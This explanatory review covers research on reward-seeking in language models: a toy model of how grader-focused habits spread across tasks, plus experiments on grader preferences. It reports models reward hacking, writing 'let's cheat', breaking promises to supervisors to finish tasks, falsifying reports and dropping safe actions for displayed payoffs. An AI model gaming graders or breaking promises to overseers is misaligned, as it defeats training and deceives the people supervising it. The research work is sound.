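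A toy model from 2026 tries to identify the conditions under which reward-seeking would become common. It divides a model's answers to a task into those that involve reasoning about how to get reward, which occur with probability p, and the rest. Reward-seeking answers earn S on average. The others earn L, which depends on skills specific to the task. The expected reward is then

pS + (1 − p)L

If p and L each have their own logit and training follows the gradient, the logits rise at rates proportional to

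reward-seeking: p(1 − p)(S − L)

task-specific skill: (1 − p)L(1 − L)

Suppose that 1% of answers are reward-seeking at first, and that these earn a reward of 0.6 while the others earn 0.4. Reward-seeking then grows at a rate of about 0.002, while the task-specific skill improves at about 0.24, which is 120 times as fast. Once the skill has caught up, reward-seeking has no advantage left and stops growing.

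Training on many tasks can reverse this. Suppose there are 200 tasks with the same starting figures, a habit of thinking about the grader carries over perfectly from each task to all the others, and task-specific skills don't carry over at all. The pushes towards reward-seeking then add up to about 0.4, while each task-specific skill still gets a push of only 0.24. In the toy model, reward-seeking wins out once there are enough different tasks, and the rarer it is to begin with, the more tasks it takes. The same pattern appeared in simulations where the tasks varied and habits carried over mainly between similar ones.

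This gives a reason to treat thoughts about reward differently from thoughts about blue walls. Working out what a grader wants might help with mathematics, programming and essays, whereas thinking about a blue wall helps only in the blue room. But the result depends on the assumption that reward-seeking answers start with an advantage. A reader objected that knowing what the grader wants may be little use to a model without the skill to provide it. Thinking about graders also takes tokens, which a length penalty would discourage. The equations are not specific to reward, so they apply equally to any habit that helps on many tasks, such as checking one's work.

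The toy model's author acknowledges several unrealistic assumptions and thinks testing the equations on existing training runs would be hopeless. He suggests instead building small models in which researchers can measure each quantity directly.

Yudelson and Ivanov provide some evidence that training on hackable tasks does not easily produce a general drive to seek reward. Their two models did seek reward more often after such training, and GPT-OSS 120b often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. But the increase was concentrated in tasks similar to the training tasks, whereas a general drive should have produced a fairly even increase wherever there was a reward to exploit. Nearly all the training tasks involved software, and a small length penalty may have discouraged exploration, so longer or more varied training might still have produced such a drive.

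### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A more direct approach is to change what earns reward and see whether the model follows. Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, used reinforcement learning in a synthetic setting where the model could see a display of its own payoff, such as a balance or a score. The model learned to pursue the displayed payoff in areas it had not trained on, even when this meant doing worse on the real task. When the researchers rewrote the display, the model followed the new version. Models that had never seen the display stayed honest. The training contained only harmless tasks about money, but when the display rewarded an unsafe action, the model also gave up a safe one that it otherwise always took. It went back to the safe action when the display was hidden.

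So the learned behaviour depended on the payoff shown, and it generalised widely. But training had rewarded the model for following the display, which makes the display a cue, like the coloured lights that signalled to pigeons when pecking would bring food. The experiment shows that a model can be trained to follow a visible payoff, but not whether ordinary training, with no such display, would make a model care about reward.

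Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested models produced by ordinary training. They wanted an equivalent of the devaluation test that would change only the model's beliefs about its grader. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt had not worked well, because models often recognised the test. One model decided to side with users over graders because it expected graders to reward that.

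Researchers trained models on invented documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts, that described what different parties prefer but never showed a model acting on those preferences. In one version, the documents said that OpenAI's grader favours a compact way of building lists in Python, while users favour explicit loops. A second copy of the model read documents with the two preferences swapped. If each copy wrote the kind of code its grader favoured, the difference between them measured how much more the grader's preference affected the model than the users' did. The documents covered both preferences because a helpful model that read only about the grader's might assume that users want whatever the grader rewards.

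As a check, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-OSS 120b to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target each time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users scored as slightly favouring the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that version. Their explanation is plausible, but it implies the method can miss a real difference.

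They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the preference for the grader grew during training. Preferences among users, leadership and European Union law, which served as the control, changed much less. If later checkpoints had simply learned the documents better, the gaps among those three should have widened too. The preference for the grader clearly grew on short programming tasks, but results on some other tasks were mixed.

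The most striking result came from a test of honesty, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could then finish the task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise after reading each set of documents.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
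| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high in the first column as in the second for the early checkpoint, and 68 times as high for the late one. The late checkpoint already broke the promise nearly 87% of the time before reading any documents, so reading that the company's leaders wanted honesty made almost no difference, while reading that the grader wanted honesty made it keep the promise. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

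This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a language model act on what it thinks earns reward. It comes from one training run, mostly on short tasks, and from checkpoints that lacked the safety training a released model gets. Training on documents may also change more than the intended belief, as it seems to have done in Jose and Stastny's experiment. The result also doesn't meet the 2022 essay's test, because the late checkpoint broke its promise in order to complete the task, rather than choosing reward over the task, and it didn't tamper with the grader.

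Højmark and colleagues also tested reward hackers that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained from the same two starting models that Yudelson and Ivanov used. On short programming tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in GPT-OSS 120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Yudelson and Ivanov may have seen only patchy hacking because their models were poor at searching for what the grader likes, whereas a model that has just learned this from documents doesn't have to search for it.

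Some evidence also comes from inside networks. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the model must have been using that representation to earn reward.

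### Reward for its own sake or for something else

A model that does what its grader rewards might pursue the grader's approval for its own sake, which researchers call terminal reward-seeking. Or it might pursue approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its other goals, which they call instrumental reward-seeking. Both would give the same results in the tests by Højmark and colleagues. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that current cases are better understood as terminal, with the model having no plan beyond pleasing the grader. A researcher who examined o3's reasoning disagrees and thinks nobody can tell yet.

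Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that even this division is too coarse. A reward-seeker, as usually described, wants a high reward on the current episode, but similar motives are at least as plausible and carry different risks. For instance, a model might care about passing tests but not about the reward for passing.

Seeking approval for its own sake and seeking it as a means to something else would lead to different behaviour once the grader is gone. A model with the first motive has nothing definite to aim at when nobody is grading, so it might carry on as before or do something unpredictable. A model with the second has no reason to keep behaving well once graders can no longer affect what it cares about. To tell the motives apart, an experimenter would have to convince a model that no grader could ever reward, penalise or retrain it again. That will probably get harder as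 models get better at recognising tests.
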